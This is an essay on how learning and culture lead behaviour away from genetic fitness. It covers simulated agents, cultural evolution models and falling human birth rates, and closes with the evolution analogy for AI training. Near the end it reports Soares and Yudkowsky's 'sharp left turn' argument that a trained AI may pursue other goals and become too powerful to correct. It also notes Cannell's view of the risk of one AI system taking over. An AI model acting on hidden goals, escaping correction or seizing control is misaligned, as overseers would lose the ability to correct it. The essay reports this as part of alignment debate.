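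More learning per generation can therefore lead behaviour away from fitness while selection makes the goals more accurate. These worlds were very simple, however. Their 16 states had the same effects on fitness throughout, and agents could not create new ones. The experiment varied the amount of learning, but it did not include the changes learners make to their own world, which cause k, the speed at which the optimum moves, to grow with their discoveries.

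### Agents that stopped mating

A much more harmful gap appeared in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), which simulated 500 agents on a grid with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. Eating a poisonous plant drained twice as much energy as an edible one supplied, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could choose whether to mate, and each parent gave a third of its energy to the child. Agents inherited preferences for certain actions, but learning could override those preferences. The reward for an action was the energy the agent gained or lost by taking it.

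Energy seems a reasonable proxy, since an agent without it dies. But mating usually used more energy than any other action, so the agents learned to avoid it. They mated about once every 3,000 time steps, while the average age in the population was 1,000. Some mating continued because each agent had to try it before learning to avoid it, and because the learning method sometimes made agents act at random. Populations that evolved without learning died out after about 1,000 steps. The learners lasted longer, but few were left after 15,000.

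Griffioen and colleagues then gave mating a fixed reward, regardless of how much energy it used, and the populations survived. Even a reward of zero was enough, because nearly every other action used energy and so had a negative reward. With larger rewards, the agents mated more, and the population improved faster at choosing edible plants.

The hiding effect appeared here too. During the first 1,000 steps, learners chose plants no better than agents that could not learn. They stayed alive partly by doing nothing, which saved energy. When the researchers halved the harm done by poisonous plants, populations survived with or without learning, but those without it improved faster at choosing food because agents that ate badly died sooner.

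The researchers chose the energy reward and did not include it in the genome, so selection could change an agent's inborn inclination to mate but not what it found rewarding. The experiment shows that fast learners with a sensible proxy can nearly stop reproducing. It does not show whether selection would have corrected the proxy in time, which Griffioen and colleagues suggest testing by making the mating reward heritable.

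### Closing the gap

Kanagawa and Doya simulated agents that inherit their reward functions with mutations. Starting from random rewards, populations evolved to find food rewarding. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some cases, which discourages wasted effort, but strongly positive in others, which can make agents too active to forage efficiently. When the researchers added poor and poisonous foods, the reward for normal food stayed steady, but the rewards for the less important foods were unstable. Selection seems to have controlled a reward closely only where errors in it greatly reduced the number of offspring.

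An evolved reward can also remain useful when circumstances change. In a doctoral thesis, Pedersen evolved a neural network to supply rewards to a learning agent. The rewards made training more stable, and continuing to learn from them let the agent maintain its performance in new circumstances.

Max Jaderberg and colleagues described DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents in *Science* in 2019. The agents' outer loop was much more responsive than that of animals, because winning was easy to measure and the rules never changed. Each time the program replaced a losing agent, it copied a better agent's learned network and rewards. The agents eventually beat strong human players.

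In Lamarckian inheritance, offspring inherit what their parents learned. The book *Out of Control* describes an experiment in which Ackley and Littman compared this with ordinary inheritance in a population of about a million simulated individuals. The Lamarckian system found solutions almost twice as good. Hinton and Nowlan explain that animals can't inherit learning this way because the body would have to reverse the whole process of development to work out which genetic changes would reproduce what the brain had learned.

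The same book recounts that Ackley edited the genes of evolved agents by hand to help them use resources they had missed. The edited agents did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller and closer to extinction. He doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This anecdote comes from a conference talk, but it illustrates how a designer can improve a measure of individual success while making a lineage more likely to die out.

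Abrantes and colleagues tried to remove the gap between reward and fitness altogether. Rewards that evolve slowly can fall out of date when many learners share a world, so the researchers calculate the reward from fitness itself:

reward to agent i at time t = Σ k(i, j), summed over every agent j alive at time t

Here k(i, j) measures how closely the genes of agent j match those of agent i. An agent receives more reward when it survives and when more copies of its genes are alive in others. Its reward at death includes an estimate of how many copies will live on afterwards. In two simple worlds, agents that learned from this reward became better at surviving and reproducing than agents produced by an advanced evolutionary algorithm.

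This is consistent with the experiment in which a bird rewarded only for eating worms caught 1.1 of them. That bird had an accurate reward but failed because its memory was poor. Abrantes and colleagues' reward removes a different source of failure, learning to pursue the wrong thing. It also requires information that no animal has. The computer can compare the genes of every agent in the simulated world at every time step, but a bird can't tell how many of its relatives are alive in the next valley.

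## How does culture widen the gap?

Much of what a bird learns about which berries are safe is lost when it dies. A child learns from other people which plants to eat and how to cook them, may later discover something new, and can teach it to unrelated children. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reports that researchers in this field commonly define culture as social information passed on through teaching, learning and imitation.

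People can copy what others have learned, so discoveries accumulate over many lifetimes. This makes culture something close to Lamarckian inheritance. If one ape worked out how to refine sugar and no others copied it, only its own diet would change. But if other apes copied it and their young improved the method, the whole population's diet would keep changing while its inherited taste for sweetness stayed almost the same.

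### A second system of inheritance

McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, explain what culture adds to the mathematics of evolution. In a purely genetic model, the current share of a gene variant, p, and the state of the environment, E, are enough to predict how p will change. With culture, we also need the share of people who follow a custom, q, and each share can affect the other:

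change in p = F(p, q, E)

change in q = G(p, q, E)

For example, q might be the share of people who keep cattle, and p the share of gene variants that let adults digest milk.

Genes and customs also spread by different routes. A person receives their genes at conception, half from each parent, but picks up customs over many years and from anyone. In *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, Boyd and Richerson (1976) conclude that the behaviour that best spreads a custom may differ from the behaviour that leaves the most children. They suggest celibate priesthoods as a possible example. A celibate priest has no children but can teach hundreds of other people's children, so the priesthood can continue for centuries.

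Some critics doubt that culture counts as inheritance, because people copy one another so inaccurately. McElreath and Henrich reply with a model in which each learner adopts the average of two other people's behaviour, plus some error. If V is the variation in behaviour and ε is the variation in the errors, then

new V = ½ × (V + ε)

Averaging alone would halve the variation, V, every generation until everyone behaved alike. But errors replace the variation that averaging removes, and V settles at ε. So people always have different versions of a custom to choose from, and the versions they prefer can spread.

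### How much faster is culture than genes?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) roughly estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, each brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Most of that learning disappears when the person dies, but if culture keeps even one part in 10,000, about 120,000 updates per generation remain.

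The estimate treats one brain update and one generation of selection as equal units of information. Pope considers this cautious, because a brain update is probably better at accumulating information. One reason to doubt that it is cautious is that most of a child's updates go into learning to walk, talk and do other things that everyone nearby can already do, which adds nothing to the culture. Another is that a generation of selection sorts the genes of a whole population.

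Assuming one bit for each update that culture keeps, culture would be about 200 times faster than selection if selection adds 600 bits a generation, and about 400,000 times faster if it adds Kimura's 0.29 bits. Nobody knows how many bits an update carries, and the share that culture keeps is also a guess. If that share were one part in a million, Pope's method would give 1,200 times instead of 100,000.

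Measurements of objects give much smaller ratios. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, such as the length of projectile points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Change looks slower over long periods, partly because reversals cancel out, so Perreault compared rates over equal intervals. Artefacts changed about 1.5 times as fast as animals over one year and 5.7 times as fast over 1,000 years. Over 1,000 years, a typical measurement changed by 42 per cent in artefacts and 6 per cent in animals.

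Scientific American reports that a later study, led by Armand Leroi, found modern culture evolving at about the same pace as many animal populations, although biologists had studied those animals in the hope of seeing rapid evolution. Perreault told Inside Science that the animals had generations of only about a year, which makes them a poor guide to how fast human genes can change. The team also had no data on computers, which Leroi expects to evolve very fast.

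These measurements don't directly contradict Pope, because size is a poor measure of information. A pot can get thicker without anyone learning anything, and a new phone may depend on thousands of discoveries yet be the same size as the old one. The measurements do show that a huge number of brain updates don't necessarily change what people make equally fast.

Culture can also change without anyone being born or dying. McElreath and Henrich describe how hybrid corn, which yielded about 20 per cent more than older varieties, reached nearly every farmer in Iowa between 1928 and 1941. They compare this with a model in which farmers copy better-performing neighbours and the new corn spreads as a gene would, with each year counting as a generation. In that model, the corn would have needed a 50 per cent advantage to spread in 13 years. The farmers evidently responded to the difference in yield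 more strongly than natural selection would have.

Drift depends less on the exact ratio than on whether selection can keep up. In the lag model, a population that survived at one speed of change died out when change was ten times faster.

### Why did human culture take off?

Pope uses the estimate to explain why humans pulled so far ahead of other animals. In this account, brains had always learned quickly, but what each generation learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on a useful amount, the learning accumulated and progress suddenly sped up. Pope also argues that AI development has no such untapped resource.

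The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the history in a reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, pointing out that many animals pass on some of what they learn or build. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10 per cent of the neurons are "mirror" neurons, which fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. If animals could already copy so much, Kulveit finds it odd that a large benefit from copying more would have gone unused for so long. Perhaps the benefits of copying more did not outweigh the drawbacks until something else changed, such as the use of fire or the invention of symbolic language.

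Kulveit imagines a world in which reciting a particular 128-bit string gives a person a 50 per cent fitness advantage, to show how different the explanation could be. People there might be very capable of passing on knowledge and still gain nothing until someone happened to find the string.

One commenter objected that without symbolic language, none of these animal channels can carry much general knowledge. Kulveit answered that this supports the reply, because language is more like new software than extra capacity. The same telephone line carries far more data with a modem at each end. Another commenter argued that Neanderthal stone tools hardly changed in 500,000 years, which would suggest that Neanderthals had reached the limit of what they could pass on. That fits Pope's account better, but it doesn't explain what raised the limit for our species.

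In both accounts, culture changes much faster than genes. Kulveit adds that culture is itself an evolutionary process, which runs on many brains at once and continues after they die. Customs that people readily copy become common, whether or not they help anyone have children. Kulveit thinks evolution kept brains mostly aligned with fitness in every species except ours.

### How a custom that lowers births can spread

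Two of the field's founding books, by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and by Boyd and Richerson (1985), used falling birth rates as a main example of culture leading people away from genetic fitness. Children can learn from their parents (vertical transmission), from other adults (oblique transmission) or from people their own age (horizontal transmission). A custom that lowers births has a disadvantage only when children learn it from their parents, because its followers have fewer children to teach.

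Colleran summarises Boyd and Richerson's account of how such a custom might start. Most people can become parents, but a company has only one head, and competition for such positions favours people who put off having children to study and work. Those who succeed are visible to everyone else. Teachers are another example, since they spend their days with other people's children and show them what a long education looks like.

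A short calculation gives the condition for such a custom to spread. Suppose that a share v of children copy their parents and the rest copy influential people. Let b be the number of births among followers of the custom, and w their influence as role models, each relative to the average person. If followers are a small share p of the population, their own children make up a share p × b of all children, and a fraction v of those copy them. Of the children who look elsewhere, a share p × w copy a follower. The custom's share in the next generation is therefore

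new p = p × [v × b + (1 − v) × w]

and the custom spreads when the part in square brackets is greater than 1. If v is 0.7 and followers have 20 per cent fewer children, so that b is 0.8, the condition is 0.56 + 0.3 × w > 1. Followers must then be at least 1.47 times as influential as the average person.

With three times the average influence, a custom that starts with 1 per cent of the population reaches about 22 per cent in ten generations and eventually takes over. A gene with the same effect on births would fall to about a tenth of its starting share in that time. With twice the average influence, the custom stops spreading at 80 per cent, because by then most role models follow it and its followers no longer stand out. If all children copied their parents, v would be 1 and no custom that lowered births could spread. This may help explain why Old Order Anabaptists, who live in fairly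 closed communities, often have large families in countries where small ones are normal.

The calculation treats influence as fixed and leaves out resistance. According to Colleran, a model by Kendal and colleagues includes conformity, the tendency to follow whatever most people do. In that model, a preference for small families can spread despite strong natural selection against it if people learn a lot from their peers and conformity to the old custom is weak.

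Death rates may also affect whether a custom of having fewer children spreads. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues model fast and slow reproducers competing for limited room in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, with people more likely to switch to slow reproduction than away from it. Suppose that, without crowding, fast reproducers have ten births a year per 100 people and slow ones have eight, and that imitation converts at most 2 per cent of the fast reproducers each year. The slow custom then takes over if fewer than 4 per cent of people die each year, and disappears if more than 5 per cent do. When few people die, crowding holds down everyone's births, so fast reproducers gain less from their higher rate while imitation continues. The death rate does not have this effect in a population that grows exponentially, without crowding.

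A custom of having few children may not last, even after it has spread. Colleran describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which children faithfully copy their parents' preferences. In this model, high fertility always eventually becomes the norm, because people who want large families raise more children who want the same. Small families persist only if people keep inventing new ways of life that lead to them.

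Colleran also notes that most of these models assume, without explaining why, that high-status people have fewer children. Economic accounts can explain this without appealing to copying, since parents who want to pay for a long education can afford fewer children. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, so a fall in births among educated people is weak evidence for either.

### Do genes hold culture on a leash?

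The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that genes hold culture on a leash. Wilson and the physicist Charles Lumsden later proposed a "tight linkage between genetic evolution and cultural history", as quoted in The New York Review of Books. On this view, genes shape minds, and those minds accept some customs more readily than others. For example, a cuisine with nothing sweet or fatty would probably attract few followers.

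There is also a more general argument that selection keeps culture on a leash. If the customs people learned tended to reduce their fitness, selection would change or remove the ability to learn them. Boyd and Richerson accept a version of this argument in their 1976 model, in which a particular custom can reduce fitness but culture as a whole can't. They compare the capacity for culture to a gene with several effects, which persists only if its benefits to fitness outweigh its harms.

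Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, tested the argument on an imaginary species called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps work out for themselves how to behave, which lowers their fitness, while others copy a random member of the previous generation. McElreath and Henrich give a simpler version. Right behaviour adds B to fitness and wrong behaviour adds nothing. Working out the right behaviour always succeeds but reduces fitness by C. In each generation, the environment changes with probability u, which makes all existing behaviour wrong.

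Let B be 1, C be 0.2 and u be 0.1. If everyone works things out alone, everyone behaves correctly and has a fitness of 0.8. The first copier pays nothing and is right nine times in ten, for an average fitness of 0.9, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 80 per cent of the time, because their fitness is then also 0.8. The share of individuals who still work things out alone is

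(B/C − 1) / (1/u − 1) = 4/9, or 44 per cent

Average fitness is therefore the same as it was before anyone copied, and about 11 per cent of the population now does the wrong thing. Selection has favoured an ability that brings no lasting gain in fitness and makes behaviour less suited to the environment. McElreath and Henrich conclude that gullibility can be an adaptation, because checking everything for oneself takes too much effort. They suspect that even Stone Age foragers did many things that were silly in terms of genetic fitness.

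The model also implies a minimum level of fitness. If copiers' fitness fell below 0.8, individuals who thought for themselves would out-reproduce them. But this minimum holds only if the genes for learning have had time to adjust. When customs change within a few generations, people's fitness can fall well below it before selection responds.

Rogers takes a middle position in the debate about how tightly genes constrain culture. The constraint is strong where people can learn almost as well on their own as by copying others. The foods that Aché foragers in Paraguay choose fit a model without culture, perhaps because the available food changes too quickly for tradition to help much. Hunting techniques are hard to invent alone and stay useful for a long time, so Rogers expects such a model to explain them poorly.

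Snerdwumps never improve what they copy, and they are no more likely to copy successful individuals than others. Rogers lists both abilities among the features that might make real culture useful. In later models, learners check whether a copied behaviour works and look for another if it doesn't, which raises average fitness. Humans clearly do some of this, and have used what they learned from one another to live both in the Amazon and in the Arctic, where a person without knowledge passed down by others would soon die.

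### When genes follow culture

McElreath and Henrich think culture can't outpace genes for ever, because cultural change slows as people settle on the same customs. Slower genetic changes then become more important. Customs also alter which genes selection favours, a process called gene-culture coevolution.

Milk is the best-known example. Most mammals, including many people, lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning. Gene variants that preserve this ability in adults are common in populations that have kept dairy animals for a long time. Dairying changed the environment in a way that favoured these variants, and the variants made dairying more valuable. In this case, genetic change closed a gap that culture had opened.

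Genetic variants that let adults digest milk sugar took a long time to spread. If a human generation lasts 25 years, a variant with a 5 per cent advantage needs about 4,700 years to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent. Herders could reduce the trouble milk sugar caused them much sooner by making aged cheese, which contains very little of it. A child can learn to make this cheese in a season.

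## Have humans drifted from reproductive fitness?

The genes for digesting milk took thousands of years to spread after dairying began, but human birth rates have changed within a single lifetime. In 1970, a woman in Mexico could expect to have seven children, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. By 2014 the average had fallen to around two, and by 2023 to 1.6.

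Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether humans have drifted from fitness, partly because they use different measures. Some look at what people want, some compare how many children people have with how many they could have, and others look at the size of the human population or its chances of survival.

### Birth rates

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Without migration, a population keeps its size in the long run if women average about 2.1 children, slightly more than the two needed to replace the parents because some children die before they can have their own. Women in Africa still average 4.0, according to Pew Research Center, but the UN expects this to fall to 2.0 by 2100.

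Global fertility may already be below replacement. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes a paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that it had probably fallen below that level by 2026, for the first time in history. They studied 236 countries and found that 219 had a downward trend of their own, with none levelling off. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that, on their figures, the world's population peaks at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN's central projection has it rising to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The population is still growing because the large generations of recent decades are having children.

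*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) looks at how many children women have over their whole lives, because yearly birth rates can dip when women postpone births. The lifetime number has fallen too, and where it has become low it has not recovered. Childlessness accounts for only 38 per cent of the decline in the advanced economies studied, and the rest comes from mothers having fewer children.

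None of this proves that anyone's fitness has fallen, because a heritable variant's fitness is measured relative to its rivals. If every couple halved the size of its family, no variant would gain an advantage. Small families could even be the better strategy if two children with a good education and an inheritance left more descendants than six children without them. Testing this possibility requires following families for several generations.

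### Do small families pay off later?

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, did this in Sweden. They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used hospital and census records to find each person's childhood family size, and national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. By then, nearly all of the cohort's grandchildren and many of their great-grandchildren had been born.

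The researchers wanted to decide between two explanations for small families. The first is that parents who have few children eventually leave more descendants, because wealth and status pass down the generations. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues instead that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit their families for the sake of these goals, because in the past the rich and respected raised more surviving children. Parents in a modern economy can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects, but nearly all children survive whatever their parents spend, so in his account status no longer works as a proxy for reproductive success.

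To compare family lines whose members were still having children, Goodman and colleagues estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness as

estimated fitness = Σ (relatedness × expected future children), summed over all living descendants

A granddaughter who could expect two children would add a quarter of two, or 0.5, while a daughter past childbearing age would add nothing.

Small families helped children get ahead. After adjustment for social class and other differences at birth, people who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They also earned more and were more likely to go to university, and the advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. Some of this advantage reached the original parents' great-grandchildren, but the size of the original family explained only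 0.3 per cent of the variation in their education, compared with 2.0 per cent for the original parents' children.

However, the descendants of small families did not reproduce more than those of large families. Large families lost more children in the first generation, but after that their descendants survived, married and had children at least as often as anyone else's. Each additional child a cohort member had was associated with about the same number of extra later descendants, even in the largest families. Cohort members averaged 1.7 children, far fewer than would have maximised their number of descendants.

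People chose their own family sizes, so those with many children may have been healthier or had more help. The study can't show that a particular couple with two children could have raised six equally well. It also covers one generation in a country with an unusually strong welfare state, where a large family may disadvantage the children less than it would elsewhere.

The estimate also leaves out help given to relatives, which counts towards inclusive fitness. But by Hamilton's rule, a woman who gives up one child of her own increases her inclusive fitness only if her help lets a full sibling raise more than two additional children. Few aunts can do that in a country where nearly every child survives anyway.

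These results favour Kaplan's explanation. But humans have drifted only if the gap has also grown. Goodman and colleagues cite some evidence that people in traditional societies have close to the number of children that maximises fitness, given their resources, although other researchers dispute it. In many of those societies, richer men also have more children, but this link has weakened or reversed in modern societies.

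### Is selection still acting?

Selection acts whenever some people have more children than others for partly genetic reasons. *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* reports that geneticists have linked dozens of places in the genome to the number of children a person has, in studies of hundreds of thousands of people born between the 1950s and 1970s.

The most discussed result concerns education. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many gene variants, and one such score partly predicts how long a person will stay in school. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* cites several studies in which people with higher scores had fewer children, though the effects appear small. It suggests an economic explanation, which is that skills that raise a person's earnings make children easier to afford but also increase the pay a parent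 gives up to spend time raising them. If the second effect is stronger, selection acts against variants that contribute to those skills.

Among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, the estimated effect of selection was about one and a half months less schooling per generation, but actual schooling rose by far more over the same period. In Iceland, selection also lowered the genetic score for schooling over the last century, although the score had been rising over the long term, according to *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. Nobody went to school for most of that earlier time, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants affect.

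The selection against education may not last either, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in births has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women.

The timing of births shows how easily culture can outpace selection. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* points out that selection strongly favours women who start having children early. Yet women in Europe and the United States started later and later in the second half of the twentieth century.

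### Could selection bring birth rates back up?

If a tendency to have large families is heritable, it should spread. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (2018), Collins and Page review studies of twins and families and conclude that genes account for 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in family size in modern populations. Among Danish women born before the country's birth rate fell, the figure was close to zero. Selection normally removes heritable variation in traits so closely tied to fitness. Collins and Page suggest that under new conditions, such as effective contraception, family size came to depend on differences between people that had not mattered before. For example, a weak desire for children may have had little effect on family size when sex led to children anyway.

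They then apply the breeder's equation, R = h² × S, to the number of children people have. Here S is the difference between the average family that children grow up in and the average number of children women have. The two differ because large families contain more children. If half of all women have one child and half have three, the average woman has two, but three-quarters of the children come from families of three, so the average child grows up in a family of 2.5. Collins and Page assume a standard statistical distribution of family sizes (the Poisson distribution), for which the difference is always exactly one child. With a heritability of 0.3, this gives

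R = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per generation

Collins and Page used the UN's projection method but replaced its assumption that fertility in low-birth countries settles around a long-term average. Under their rule, a country with 1.5 births per woman would return to 2.1 after two generations, or 60 years. This change raised the forecast for the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman worldwide, and from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion people.

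Kolk, Cownden and Enquist find a similar recovery in their cultural model, in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. When a way of life with few children first appears, people whose preferences suit it take it up, and births fall quickly. Births recover later as people who still want large families become a bigger share of each generation. Collins and Page point out that births can stay low in this model if new ways of life keep appearing rapidly.

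Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, dispute that inheritance guarantees a recovery. Suppose that women in a high-fertility group have F daughters each and that a share p of those daughters keep to the group's habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

In their example, F is 1.2 and p is 80 per cent, so the product is 0.96. Other women average 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of those daughters switch to having large families. Even with these recruits, the population shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation. But it would grow if p were just two percentage points higher, at 82 per cent.

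Arenberg and colleagues also show that births have been falling in the groups that were expected to dominate the population. Across women born between 1950 and 1989, the number of children women had by age 30 fell in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups within India, divided by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. Religious women in the United States have more children than other women, but family size fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

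Collins and Page's rule implies that births always rise once a country has completed its transition to small families, but this has not happened in rich countries over the past half-century. The rule has no term for continuing cultural change. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of life or technologies could delay the recovery. One of them later wrote, in a comment under Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, that it is fair to question whether births will return above replacement.

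Selection is probably raising birth rates, but so far culture has lowered them faster. Half a century without a recovery is only about two generations, which is too short to rule out a slow genetic response.

### What do people want?

Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues that humans do not pursue fitness even now that they understand it. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* quotes him as saying that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, since they can't reason about inclusive fitness. Humans can, he says, but they invented condoms rather than eating and having sex for the sake of fitness.

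Soares also gives the example of sperm donation. It would strongly appeal to a man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible, because other people would bear his children and raise them at their own expense. If he raised two children himself and fathered ten more by donating, he would have twelve, six times as many as without donating. If most men wanted to maximise their descendants, they would compete fiercely for places as donors and pay to donate, but they don't.

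Jacob Cannell, who wrote the essay that quotes Soares, replies that some people consciously try to leave as many descendants as they can, and thinks the old nobility's concern with bloodlines was similar. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, answers Soares by pointing out that most people still want children. The Swedish figures are consistent with that, since about three-quarters of the cohort had at least one child and some of the others died young.

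Wanting children is different from wanting reproductive fitness. A man who wants to raise two children may not care about having a hundred he will never meet, even though they would do far more to spread his genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that most people want a future full of people like themselves, and that this amounts to wanting their genes to spread. That is hard to reconcile with how few people take the easiest opportunities to spread them.

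Soares is right about motives, then, but the gap between what people want and reproductive fitness isn't new. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the 1960s, so people can't have stopped pursuing it. People have always felt hunger, lust and love for their children, but the number of descendants these motives lead to has changed.

### Was there a target to drift from?

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI alignment, questions whether evolution ever had a single objective for people to abandon. Sotala treats fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and the traits it favours can change. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote do well among vulnerable neighbours. Once the neighbours are immune, producing the poison and antidote wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that make neither. Thick fur and a love of exercise also help in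 some conditions and waste energy in others.

Sotala accepts that old drives can have new results in a new environment, and objects only to the stronger claim that evolution optimised humans for one thing and they then abruptly turned away from it. Our ancestors would recognise most of our motives. People have always hated disease, so our ancestors would have understood a story about magicians who banished one for ever, even without knowing how vaccines work. Sotala also notes that most people still want children and that low birth rates are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last.

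One critic agreed with most of these facts but didn't think they undermined the argument. Some drives, such as blinking, specify the behaviour itself, while others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. A change in knowledge can therefore suddenly produce behaviour that selection never tested. For example, people with ordinary human motives eradicated smallpox once they had learned how, though nobody could have done so for most of history.

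Sotala's point means we can't treat fitness as a goal that evolution once set. But we can still compare how many children people have with how many they could have, because that comparison doesn't require a goal. The test is whether people would have left more descendants if they had had more children in the same circumstances. In Sweden they apparently would have, which is the best evidence that humans have drifted.

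Whether humans have drifted from reproductive fitness depends on what we compare them with. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* wrote that humans are "doing way better than chance but way worse than the optimum". No animal reaches the optimum, so falling short of it isn't in itself drift. The case for drift depends on the shortfall having grown since birth rates began to fall.

### How many humans are there?

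Cannell prefers to count people, and estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by something like the number of copies of their genes. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* gives a world population of about 8.3 billion for 2026. Cannell considers Soares's complaint beside the point, arguing that an engineer should look at how well a design performs before objecting to one odd feature.

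Critics replied that natural selection doesn't favour large populations as such. One of them imagined two gene variants. Variant A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Variant B does the reverse. A spreads to every member of the species and B disappears, even if this drives the species to extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that carriers of A always have 5 per cent more young than the rest, and that everyone's reproduction falls by 20 per cent once all of them carry it. A previously stable population will then shrink by 16 per cent per generation, although selection favoured A at every step.

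Cannell answered that groups and species compete too, so a variant that destroys its own species loses in the end. The critic thought this kind of selection was far weaker than selection among genes within a population. He also accused Cannell of choosing the measure after seeing the result, which can make any extreme outcome of a search look like a success.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a subtler case for judging by population size. A stronger drive to reproduce might have left our ancestors less time for activities that eventually led to industry and a population explosion. If so, a stronger drive would have resulted in fewer people. As the same commenter objected, nobody knows how to test this.

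The critics are right about what selection favours. Variants that raise births can become rarer in a growing population or more common in a shrinking one, so we can't judge from the number of people alive whether humans have drifted from fitness. That number does show that brains with so much freedom have not so far been a disaster for the human lineage.

In a later exchange, Cannell considered what would happen if one medieval person suddenly took over the world by magic. Cannell gave a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by evolution's measure, and accepted that a single AI system taking over would pose a similar risk. Humans have succeeded as a species partly because billions of people want different things and none of them decides for everyone.

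### Will the species last?

Cannell also argues from the fossil record that intelligence does not regularly make species lose interest in reproducing. If it did, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by clever dinosaurs or elephants that then died out, but there are none. Cannell admits that we could not belong to a species that had already gone extinct in this way, but thinks we would still see traces of others that had.

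The absence of ruins left by other species is weak evidence, because it suggests that no other species on Earth reached this stage. That leaves only humans to judge from, and the human case isn't over. Cannell notes that people have used some form of contraception for at least 5,000 years, but birth rates below replacement across most of the world are new.

Extinction through low births would take a long time, which would give selection time to act. If women averaged 1.5 children indefinitely and a generation lasted 30 years, the population would take about 800 years to fall below a million. At Collins and Page's rate, selection would return fertility to replacement level in two generations. At a tenth of that rate, it would take 20 generations, and roughly 300 million people would be left.

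That calculation assumes that culture stops pushing births down. One commenter on Cannell's essay expected groups with large families to eventually outnumber everyone else, because natural selection corrects errors. Another doubted that such groups could stay separate long enough, since their children keep adopting the habits of the people around them. If each generation found new reasons to have fewer children, as in Kolk and colleagues' model, births could stay low however strongly selection favoured people who resisted the previous ones.

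## Does training an AI resemble evolution building a brain?

Nobody writes an AI system's goals by hand, just as nobody designed human desires. Developers start with a neural network whose connections have random strengths, called parameters. An algorithm called gradient descent works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the network's errors, adjusts it in that direction, and repeats this many times. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict human writing this way. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

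Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect AI training to go wrong as evolution did. Natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. They argue that rewarding helpfulness in training can similarly produce an AI with other goals, and that people may not find out until the AI is too powerful to correct.

### The sharp left turn

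In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI will master subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the world. It would probably not need training in its most impressive skills, just as humans reached the Moon without having evolved under selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this change the "sharp left turn" and expects the AI's good behaviour to break down at the same time. The AI would not need to redesign itself first, since humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

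Soares's main evidence is that humans didn't adopt inclusive fitness as their goal even once they could understand it. He adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace enjoying a good meal with calculating how eating affects their fitness.

Yudkowsky explains this difference between beliefs and goals in *AGI Ruin*, an essay of the same year. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so experience corrects it whatever the learner wants. An engineer with a wrong theory of combustion, for example, will see rockets explode. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that scores perfectly in training and produces different behaviour only in situations that training never included. Many kinds of training therefore push a system towards the same general competence but leave open what it uses that competence for, which Soares calls a "free parameter". The slogan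 "capabilities generalise further than alignment" summarises this argument.

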